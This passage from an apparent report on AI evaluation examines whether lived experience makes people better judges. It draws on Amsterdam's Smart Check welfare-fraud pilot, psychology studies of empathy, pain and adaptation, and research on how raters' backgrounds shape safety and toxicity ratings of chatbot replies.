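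One of their case studies shows how easily an evaluation can draw on knowledge of the patient's perspective without giving patients a say. They praise the evaluation of AMIE, a medical chatbot, for including that perspective. AMIE did better than primary care doctors on 24 of 26 measures in that part of the evaluation, but the ratings came from actors playing patients. A good actor may be able to tell whether a doctor seems to listen, but can't exercise a patient's right to a say, because the chatbot's recommendations don't affect the actor's own health.

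### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam consulted affected people about Smart Check, a statistical model that scored applications for welfare benefits, and they told the city to stop. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was much simpler than a language model, but the city still had to settle who should decide whether its scores were acceptable.

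Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the choice of whom to investigate. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and had it score each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and save €2.4 million a year. They also knew the risks from an earlier national scandal, in which the government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

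The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council's 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates, among them Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. After hearing the council's criticisms, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could cause bias, such as age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The members added that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

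The city continued, and its first tests, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Developers corrected this by reweighting the past cases in the training data. The city then stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

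From April to July 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how the journalists could examine this independently. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' code and sent back the totals. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated the project cost more than €500,000.

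### What the council's objections rested on

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Strong feelings might be a reason to double-check the members' objections if those were only predictions, but several objections from the council and other advocates were not predictions.

| Objection | What it rested on |
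|---|---|
| The model might discriminate | Knowledge, which tests could confirm or refute |
| Officials could hide behind the model, making mistakes harder to correct | Knowledge, partly from years of dealing with officials |
| With so little fraud, the model is disproportionate | Knowledge of the fraud rate, and a judgment about what burden is acceptable |
| The experiment affects fundamental rights | A moral and legal claim, which needs no experience of welfare |
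| The city should deal with low benefits, paperwork and its distrust of recipients | Knowledge of recipients' lives, and a claim to a say in the city's priorities |

The objection about proportion shows how the two can combine. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones, so four out of five people flagged would be innocent. (These error rates are invented, and Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud.) Anyone with the city's data could do this calculation, but it does not settle whether catching 24 people is worth investigating 97 others. Recipients have a strong claim to be heard on that question because the 97 come from among them.

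Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, and said that possible discrimination was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. That is some evidence that the members understood the problem better than Deloitte did. But it is only one case, and people who oppose a project will look prescient whenever it fails. Lived experience was also not necessary to foresee the trouble. Sennay Ghebreab, a scientist at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations would pick up past biases, and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought the project had problems that nobody could fix.

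A right to be heard would have mattered most if the pilot had gone well, with Smart Check flagging fewer people and treating every group equally. The prediction of discrimination would then have been wrong, but recipients could still have complained that the city experimented on their applications after the body representing them had asked it not to. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, had a similar complaint on behalf of the council, which learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. IJmker thought officials were informing the councillors rather than asking them to decide.

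Being owed a say does not by itself entitle the Participation Council to a veto. When the city stopped using Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. Applicants whom caseworkers wrongly flag are affected too, and a better model might have spared some of them. Van der Vliet answered that her group had always called the existing system discriminatory. To be fair to all these applicants, the city would at least have had to answer the Participation Council's objections in public and let elected councillors vote before the model scored real applications.

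Accountability eventually had an effect, but through the elected politicians. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot with so much bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The Participation Council's letter had not stopped the project twenty months earlier. Consultation had not produced trust either, since the members stopped taking part after six months.

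*Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) said the Participation Council had given "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, which could easily lead readers to think the council's members had supported the project. The city government had already abolished the council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published decision does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, though no regulation required it to.

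## Whether going through something makes people better judges of it

People's claim to a say in a decision does not depend on their judging well, but the experience view and standpoint theory both assume that going through a hardship can make people better judges of it. Most people seem to agree. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) asked two groups of Americans about this, and 77% of one group and 81% of the other predicted that someone who had been through a similar experience would understand another person's emotions more accurately. Psychologists have tested this prediction, and so far it has not held up well. Experience does change people's judgments in other ways, sometimes for the better.

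### Accuracy, concern and feeling understood

People use the word "empathy" for several things that do not always go together. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, separate sharing another person's feeling from working out what that person feels, and report that children begin to share feelings earlier. Three things matter when one person judges another's situation:

- Accuracy is being right about what the other person thinks or feels.
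- Concern is caring about the other person.
- Felt understanding is the other person's own sense that someone has understood them.

A kind nurse can be wrong about what a patient fears, and a con man can be right about it without caring.

In *Giving Birth to Empathy* (2010), Sara Hodges and colleagues showed videos of 20 new mothers to 60 other women. Twenty of the viewers had never been mothers, 20 were pregnant with their first child, and 20 had just given birth to their first. Women whose own experience was closer to the mothers' felt more concern for them. When the mothers saw the viewers' responses, they felt better understood by these women. But these women were no more accurate than the others in judging what the mothers thought and felt. Viewers who had just given birth tended to project their own experiences onto the mothers.

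Israelashvili and colleagues knew of no other study that had tested the question directly, and they note that the sample was small. With 20 women in each group, a difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only about one time in three, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They did find differences in concern and felt understanding with the same 60 women, which suggests that any effect on accuracy was weaker.

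Women without children may have kept up by using what they knew about new mothers in general. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues had 161 people guess what new mothers were thinking, and found that general beliefs about new mothers made the guesses more accurate. Someone who has read that new mothers are often exhausted and worried about feeding will be right much of the time. Such general knowledge is bronze knowledge in Cath's sense, and it fails when a mother is not typical.

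Making people feel understood also matters less for an evaluator than for a doctor or a friend. The mothers in Hodges's study saw how the viewers had responded to them, but the woman with fibromyalgia never sees the evaluator's scores, only the reply they led to. An evaluator who shares her illness may care more about her, but this helps her only if it leads the evaluator to choose a better reply.

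### When a similar experience gets in the way

Israelashvili and colleagues then tested how accurately people judge others' emotions, in four studies with 803 participants. They preregistered two of the studies, publishing their predictions and methods beforehand. Participants watched videos of young women describing real troubles, such as a partner who seemed to be cheating or a parent who was ill. For each video, participants rated how strongly the woman felt ten emotions and how familiar her experience was to them. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the emotion ratings with the woman's own.

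Participants who were more familiar with an experience were less accurate about the woman's emotions, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Across the four studies, the standardised association was −0.37, where 0 means no relationship. Distress may explain this. In the last study, people who knew the experience well felt more distressed by the video, and distressed people were less accurate. People who knew the experience well also felt more concern, which was associated with slightly better accuracy, but the effect of distress was about three times as large.

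These results are weaker evidence against the value of lived experience than they may seem. The familiarity question gave the example "it has happened to me, or to someone I know", so it did not separate people who had been through the trouble from people who knew someone who had. The researchers also could not choose who had been through an experience. Finally, some people choose high numbers on every scale, so they would report high familiarity and distress and overrate the women's emotions. That could produce much of this pattern even if experience made no difference.

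One result from the second study avoids these problems. The researchers varied whether participants first rated how they would feel in the woman's situation or how she felt. Those who rated themselves first were off by a total of 19.8 points over the ten scales, compared with 18.5 for those who rated her first. The effect is small, but the order of the questions caused it. A company that wants raters to judge how a user will take a reply should probably not first ask the raters how they would take it.

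### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

Supporters of testimony hope that an overseer can make up for missing experience by imagining another person's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether imagining oneself in someone's place makes people more accurate. (Amin and colleagues use "perspective-taking" differently, to mean estimating a group's judgment.) In 25 experiments, participants tried to read emotions from faces, eyes and postures, to spot fake smiles and lies, or to predict a stranger's or partner's preferences. The researchers told some participants to imagine themselves in the other person's place and gave others no such instruction.

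In the first fifteen experiments, people told to imagine the other person's perspective tried harder to do so but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Imagining did make people rely less on their own point of view, but relying less on it is not always an advantage. Couples tend to have similar opinions, so a husband who assumes that his wife agrees with him will often be right.

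The final experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about those questions.

| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Answers exactly right | Answers they thought were right |
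|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements that the couples had discussed. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, so learning one answer didn't help predict the others. Patients' opinions are probably more connected, so a few good questions might reveal more. The couples had been together for ten years on average, but still thought they had got about twice as many answers right as they had. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this research, also concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, and that people can rarely tell whether their method works.

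This is a problem for Faulkner's view that a good enough imagination can give a listener the speaker's own knowledge. It is less of a problem for Cath, whose ambulance officer gains silver knowledge by combining her memories with what soldiers have written, because Eyal and colleagues tested imagination without any new information. Their results also give an evaluator a reason to prefer Reply A, which asks the woman with fibromyalgia how she feels the day after she exercises, over Reply B, which has to assume an answer.

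### Judging how bad a pain is

Laws against torture usually define it by how severe the pain is, and the people who apply them are rarely in pain at the time. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) ran four experiments on whether being in pain changes people's judgments of torture. People feeling a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely to call the method torture, or unethical, than people who were not in pain, a difference the researchers call an empathy gap. This difference does not by itself show which group is right, because people in pain could be overestimating the pain of torture as easily as the others could be underestimating it.

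Hospitals offer a better standard of comparison, because patients can say how much pain they are in. *Professionals Underestimate Patients' Pain* (Seers et al., 2018) reviewed 80 studies in which health professionals and patients had rated the same pain. In 62 of them, the professionals rated the pain lower than the patients did, and the gap tended to grow as the pain became more severe. Some of the gap may arise because patients and professionals mean different things by 7 out of 10. Still, nearly all of these doctors and nurses had felt pain themselves, and that did not stop them from rating their patients' pain too low.

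The few people born unable to feel pain show more directly what someone can judge without the experience. According to *Pain suffering and the self* (2024), they feel distress when they look at pictures of injuries. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) describes brain scans of such patients, in which the insula and cingulate cortex responded to scenes of other people in pain. These regions are also active when most people feel pain. But the patients also used additional areas at the front of the brain, so they may use reasoning to understand what other people understand through feeling.

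*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared how twelve patients born with an insensitivity to pain and other people judge the pain of others. The patients judged pain from facial expressions and from situations described in words much as other people did. But when they watched video clips of painful events that didn't show how the injured person reacted, they rated the pain lower on average and disagreed more among themselves. They seem to need words or a visible reaction to judge how much something hurts, whereas other people can draw on memories of being hurt.

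The woman with fibromyalgia has described her pain in words, and patients who cannot feel pain judged cases of that kind as well as other people did. Someone who has never felt pain might be more likely to misjudge a case in which a user sends a video of an accident without comment. But people who cannot feel pain are an imperfect guide to AI evaluators, because they can still have other relevant experiences, such as fear, loneliness and bereavement.

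Living with a lot of pain does not clearly make people more responsive to pain in others. Some people, including some with chronic pain, feel pain when they see someone else hurt. *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion* (Derbyshire, Osborn and Brown, 2013) links this response to earlier pain and to a tendency to blur the line between oneself and others. But *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites studies in which people with chronic pain showed a weaker response to others' pain in the brain areas that register bodily sensation. Neither result shows how well these people would judge a stranger's message.

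### Less patience from people who coped

Each March, people in Chicago jump into icy water in a polar plunge. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, asked 54 participants about Pat, a fictional plunger who gets too cold while waiting and goes home. People who answered before their plunge rated their compassion for Pat at 4.60 out of 7 on average. Those who answered in the week afterwards averaged 3.54 and felt more contempt for him. The first group may have been unusually sympathetic because they were about to get very cold themselves.

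Two more studies also included people who were still going through the experience. In one, students judged an employee who was too exhausted to finish a memory test. Some students had just spent twenty minutes on the same test, some had taken it a week before, and some had only seen sample questions. In the other, people with different histories of unemployment judged a man who gave up looking for work and began selling drugs.

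| Judgment | Going through it now | Went through it before | Never went through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the employee (0 to 100) | 54.3 | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| Willingness to rehire the employee (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.36 | 4.78 |
| How hard it is to overcome unemployment (1 to 7) | 5.48 | 4.60 | 5.01 |

People who had come through the experience were the harshest judges every time. Ruttan and colleagues think these people could no longer recall how strong the feeling was but did remember that they had managed. Knowing that the test was easier than it looked does not fully explain their harshness, because the students still taking it knew this too and were the most generous. The main statistical test compared people who had come through the experience with the other two groups combined. The table's evidence that they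 were harsher than people who had never been through it is therefore weaker than its evidence that they were harsher than people still going through it.

A study of 323 people compared those who had been bullied by classmates with those who had not. When a bullied student lashed out and injured others, the people who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than the others did (4.89 against 5.43 out of 7). When he put up with the bullying, they felt slightly more (5.98 against 5.68), though this difference could be due to chance. When he lashed out because he was grieving for a sibling, a history of being bullied made no difference. They were less compassionate only when someone failed to cope with what they had coped with themselves. In a separate survey, most people expected the opposite, with 99 of 112 respondents saying that a teacher who had overcome bullying would punish the student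 more leniently than a teacher who had never been bullied.

The cases were fictional, and the researchers had little evidence about people who had themselves failed to cope. Ruttan and colleagues also concede that the harsher judges may be right about what is possible, just as an experienced plunger is right to tell a nervous beginner that the cold is bearable. By contrast, Lim and DeSteno (2015), in *Suffering and Compassion*, linked past adversity in general to greater empathy and compassion, and Ruttan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adults who had once had acne felt more for a teenager who had it. These findings are compatible with the harsher judgments, since a person can feel for others in the same trouble and still lose patience with those who give up.

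Many messages to chatbots come from people who are not coping. A rater who recovered from fibromyalgia by exercising through the pain might be impatient with a woman who has given up exercising, and choose Reply B. A company that recruited this rater for her lived experience would probably expect the opposite, as most people in the survey did.

### Valuing life with an illness or disability

Health economists ask people to rate life with a particular condition, and some governments use the answers when deciding which treatments to fund. Patients often give higher ratings than the public does. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that about 54% of those with serious, lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The paradox is that outsiders expect their quality of life to be much worse.

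One explanation is that patients adapt, so their lives really do become better than they were just after the diagnosis. Another is that healthy people imagine the condition badly. They may think only about what a patient has lost and forget that she still has friends and television, or they may not foresee that she will get used to it. The two explanations can both be true, and Riis and colleagues (2005) found evidence for both in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They compared healthy people with patients of similar backgrounds whose kidneys had failed and who needed regular sessions on a dialysis machine. Handheld computers prompted everyone to record their mood at intervals during the week. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy if they were on dialysis.

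In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) tried to correct the public's estimates of life with a disability. People gave higher ratings after remembering how their feelings about past setbacks had faded, but not after thinking about the parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged. This suggests that their main mistake is failing to foresee that people adapt, and that they can partly correct it by using experiences they already have, much as Cath recommends.

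Patients' ratings have problems too. Someone who has been in pain for six years may now call a day "good" that she would once have called terrible, so her rating has risen more than her life has improved. A dialysis patient can be as cheerful as her neighbours and still badly want a new kidney, so her good mood does not mean that the illness does her no harm. Patients' and the public's valuations also don't differ in every comparison. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference between them, while one by Peeters and Stiggelbout in 2010 found that patients gave higher valuations.

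Where there is a gap, healthy raters could favour the wrong replies, and the mistake could be easy to miss. Someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may ask a chatbot about a holiday and get a reply that opens by saying how hard her life must be. A healthy rater who imagines paralysis as constant misery might score the reply highly for empathy, while a wheelchair user might find it insulting.

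### Current and former patients

The woman in the wheelchair still has her condition, while the people in Ruttan and colleagues' studies who had lost their patience were no longer going through their hardships. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared current and former colostomy patients. A colostomy is an operation, sometimes reversible, that redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. The researchers asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Former patients rated life with one as worse than current patients did.

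Former patients can compare life with a condition to life without it, but memory appears to mislead people in more than one direction. People who used to be unemployed thought unemployment was easier to overcome than people who were out of work did, while people who used to have a colostomy thought it was worse than people who still had one did. The reason may be that finding a job feels like a personal success, which makes the difficulty look smaller, whereas a reversed colostomy mostly brings relief. No study has tested this explanation, so it is hard to predict which way a particular former patient will err.

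Present feeling therefore seems to matter more than past experience when people judge how severe a condition is or how forgiving to be of someone struggling with it. But it does not make people accurate judges of each other. The new mothers in Hodges's study were still going through the experience, and they projected it onto the women they watched. A rater who is in pain today may likewise notice that Reply B sounds dismissive but be wrong about whether the woman who asked would mind.

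A company that recruits people with lived experience should record whether each person still has the condition and how long they have had it. Someone diagnosed last month can report the shock of the diagnosis but has had little time to adapt, so she may misjudge advice for people who have been ill for years. If current and former patients score the same replies differently, averaging their scores would hide a disagreement the company could learn from, especially when the replies are to users who have given up on a treatment.

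## How raters' experience changes their judgments

Researchers who collect ratings of text usually record a rater's age, gender, race or education, but rarely whether the rater has been ill, homeless or bereaved. Most studies of raters therefore compare demographic groups, assuming that people in a group share some experiences. A few recent studies have tried to find out what the raters have experienced.

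### Early studies of who does the rating

Most of this research is about offensive language. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem found that hate speech detectors worked better when trained on experts' labels than on amateurs'. But experts may have learned as much from study as from experience, and later researchers looked at raters' identity instead. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same comments, many of which mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one belonged to neither group. The pools judged the comments differently, which the researchers attribute to small differences in how each pool read them.

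Raters' judgments vary with their beliefs as well as their identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, reports that conservative raters, and raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Two raters of the same race can hold very different beliefs, so comparing raters by race alone will miss some of the differences between them.

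Experience can make raters more or less strict. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* drew on 17,280 raters and found that LGBTQ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic. People who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to do so, possibly because they had grown used to abuse.

### How far safety ratings differ by group

Most projects collect too few ratings per text to compare groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to collect far more in *DICES Dataset*, starting from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They chose 350 of these for DICES-350, the part of the dataset that Amin and colleagues used, and asked 123 Americans to rate the chatbot's last reply in every one. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups defined by age and race.

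Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%. A second part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States for each of 990 conversations.

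Many of the conversations are harmless. In one reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people, the user says they are fine and the chatbot tells them they needn't keep talking to it. Other conversations are not harmless. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States explains the gap. That is plausible, but they chose the example to illustrate a difference. With groups this small, a handful of the 350 conversations could also show a gap this large by chance.

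To look for differences across all the conversations, they combined both parts of DICES and fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

rating = α + rᵢ + cⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + error

Here α is a baseline, rᵢ is how strict rater i tends to be, and cⱼ is how unsafe conversation j tends to seem. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 if not, and its β measures how much belonging to that group changes the rating. Including rᵢ prevents one very strict rater from making a whole group look strict.

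Race and gender had little clear effect separately, but some combinations of the two had a clear effect. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. Age also mattered, though Homan and colleagues contradict themselves about whether older or younger raters were stricter. Indigenous raters' judgments varied most with how harmful experts thought a conversation was. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. However, there were only ten Indigenous raters, and they came from very different peoples.

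Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. They measured agreement on a scale like that of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance, and divided agreement inside the group by agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a view of its own. These are the combinations of race and gender in DICES-350 that stood out:

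| Group | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

When many groups are tested, some ratios stand out by chance. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for this, only the ratio for White men, a group of nine raters, still stood out. These men agreed with each other largely because they called conversations safe about three times as often as unsafe. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Agreement was low within and across groups, so knowing a rater's race and gender says little about how that rater will judge a particular conversation.

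In DICES-350, the company's own specialists in online safety disagreed with the majority of a diverse pool of raters on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the specialists called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. So the pool's diversity did not make its majority more cautious than the experts.

Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic groups as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure. DICES shows that Black and White raters disagreed about the lynching conversation, but it doesn't record what any of them had been through.

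### Talking about one's own life before rating

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether raters judge posts differently just after thinking about their own lives. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of them for experience relevant to the posts they would rate. Of that half, those rating posts about immigration had migrated, those rating posts about religion belonged to a minority faith, and those rating posts about gender were women or people who were not heterosexual or not cisgender.

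The researchers created 30 hard-to-judge posts, ten on each subject. Each could pass as an ordinary opinion and contained no slurs, but echoed language used by people who want to exclude a group. One reads, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." Some readers will take this as a complaint about government policy, while others will recognise the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. The researchers expect smaller effects on ordinary posts, because they selected posts on which a person's background was likely to matter.

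Sixty of the raters went through a preparatory stage:

1. They read a short story about a local conflict, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religious holiday.
2. A language model asked them up to five questions about how the story related to their own lives. It had instructions to cover matters such as upbringing, language, class, race, gender and disability without naming them as topics.
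3. The model turned their answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which they could reread while rating.

The other 44 did none of this. Everyone then rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), for a total of 1,040 ratings. They explained each rating in at least 50 words and scored how relevant the post felt to their identity or experience.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | Without the conversation | After the conversation |
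|---|---|---|
| Harm, raters recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Harm, other raters | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Personal relevance, raters recruited for relevant experience | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| Personal relevance, other raters | 2.68 | 3.19 |

Overall, raters who had the conversation gave the posts 3.12 for harm, compared with 2.78 for those who had not (p = .029). Raters recruited for relevant experience found the posts more relevant, but their harm ratings were only slightly higher, at about 3.04 against 2.91, and the difference was not significant (p = .61). This does not rule out an effect of experience, because a study of this size would miss a real difference of 0.3 about half the time, and seven of the people recruited as lacking the experience said they had it.

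The conversation raised harm ratings by 0.28 among raters recruited for their experience and by 0.40 among the others. This difference is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The raters' written explanations show a clearer difference. Munir and colleagues analysed 240 of them, from 24 people. Raters not recruited for experience mentioned some aspect of their own lives in 10% of explanations without the conversation and 48% with it. For recruited raters, the figures were 37% and 57%.

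Raters often drew on experience that a recruiter would not have looked for. Some heterosexual men judged posts about gender by thinking about class or the region where they grew up. They used one experience to make sense of another, which is close to what Cath calls silver knowledge. Drawing on their own experience did not always make raters stricter. Several said a post was probably harmless because nothing in their own lives had led them to see a hidden meaning in it.

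Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's experience is more like a state than a fixed attribute, and that a task can activate it or leave it dormant. Someone who has migrated may still rate posts about migrants by applying the definition of hate speech she was given, as anyone else would. The raters' explanations fit this conclusion. When people used a theme from their account of their own lives, 73% of their explanations appealed to their experience, their identity or familiar patterns of exclusionary language. When they didn't use one, the share was only 30%, not significantly higher than among raters who had skipped the conversation.

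If this is right, a company that recruits a woman with fibromyalgia and gives her a rubric may benefit little from her experience of the illness. It might benefit more if it first asked about her last doctor's appointment. But Israelashvili and colleagues found that people judged a stranger's emotions slightly less accurately after rating how they themselves would feel. Munir and colleagues could not check whether their raters became more or less accurate, because the posts had no correct ratings.

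### Whether raters did what the study seemed to want

The conversation may instead have changed the ratings through what psychologists call a demand effect. People who had just spent several minutes discussing prejudice and belonging could easily guess that the researchers were interested in hidden harm, and may have tried to help by finding it. Munir and colleagues accept that this explanation fits the higher harm ratings as well as their own does.

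Their main argument against it is that ratings became more varied, whereas obliging raters should have moved in the same direction and agreed more. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and about 2.32 bits when ratings spread evenly over a five-point scale. Average entropy was 1.88 bits without the conversation and 2.05 with it. Agreement between raters, already close to chance, was 0.111 without the conversation and 0.066 with it.

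This argument helps but doesn't settle the matter. Without the conversation, raters chose "clearly harmful" only 9.5% of the time, so the top of the scale was almost empty. If some raters felt pressure to find harm and others ignored it, ratings would also spread out. The results differ by subject, too:

- On religion, average harm rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the variety of ratings stayed about the same, which is what a demand effect would produce.
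- On gender, average harm barely changed, but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Pressure to find harm cannot easily explain that.
- Among people who rated the immigration posts, more than half of all participants, agreement was slightly higher with the conversation (0.096 against 0.082).

The story is another possible cause. Someone who has just read about hostile reviews and a boycott may find the next post about religion more threatening, whatever their own experience. The comparison group read no story and had no conversation, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A better comparison group would read the same story and then talk for as long about something unrelated to their own lives.

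The language model may also have influenced people by rewriting what they said. Munir and colleagues checked 12 of the accounts it wrote and found that five contained something the participant's answers did not support. A rater who rereads such an account is relying partly on what the model added, not only on her own experience.

### Asking raters to explain where they stand

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on their identities while rating as well as beforehand. The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and abilities or disabilities, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a skincare product. Finally, they marked the passages that had influenced them, linked each to a part of their identity, and explained the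 connection.

Raters drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman judged the job advertisement mainly as a woman and the skincare advertisement mainly as a Black person, a change that a form filled in at recruitment would miss. Raters who shared an insecurity could still judge the same text differently. When the skincare advertisement promised "flawless fairness", a Black woman who was unhappy with her skin said the promise made her feel good, whereas a white woman thought it implied that she was not pretty enough.

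Some raters noticed limits in their own knowledge. One woman called a job advertisement very fair, then realised on rereading it that asking for native English speakers would exclude people who spoke the language perfectly well. Others admitted that they tended to overlook disability. A company could use such remarks to decide where it needs a rater with different experience.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that reflection changed anyone's rating. The researchers also filled both texts with obvious cues about fairness and required raters to name a part of their identity, so it is unsurprising that they did. One woman criticised the skincare advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but labelled her comment "gender", so a company that used only the labels would have misunderstood her.

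### When disagreement helps

Companies usually treat disagreement between raters as a sign of poor work, and many would count Munir and colleagues' conversation as a failure because it reduced agreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that removing disagreement can do harm. They call the problem perspectival homogenization, when part of a system's development suppresses relevant differences of opinion without good reason. A majority vote deletes the minority's view, an average dilutes it, and a company can lose it earlier by never recruiting the people who hold it.

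Raters who disagree with the majority may have relevant experience that the others lack, or they may have made a mistake. Suppose ten people rate a reply to a wheelchair user who asked about a holiday. Eight rate it kind and two rate it insulting. If those two are the only wheelchair users in the group, a majority vote discards the most useful ratings. If they confused the two ends of the scale, the vote corrects a mistake. An agreement score can't distinguish these cases because it is the same in both.

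Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore do not recommend more disagreement for its own sake, and they warn that belonging to a disadvantaged group is different from having a standpoint. They suggest, among other things, that people exchange reasons as well as verdicts. A wheelchair user who explains that the reply assumes her life is miserable gives the other eight something to check against the text. Someone who misread the scale will usually notice the mistake when asked to explain their rating.

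They also argue that disagreement is useful on questions of fact as well as matters of taste. If nine raters call a medical answer complete and one says it omits a dangerous drug interaction, the question has a correct answer, and the lone rater may be right. The developers should look up the interaction and correct whoever was wrong. When raters disagree about which of two safe replies is kinder, there may be nothing to correct, and the developers need to decide whose reaction matters for the users they have in mind.

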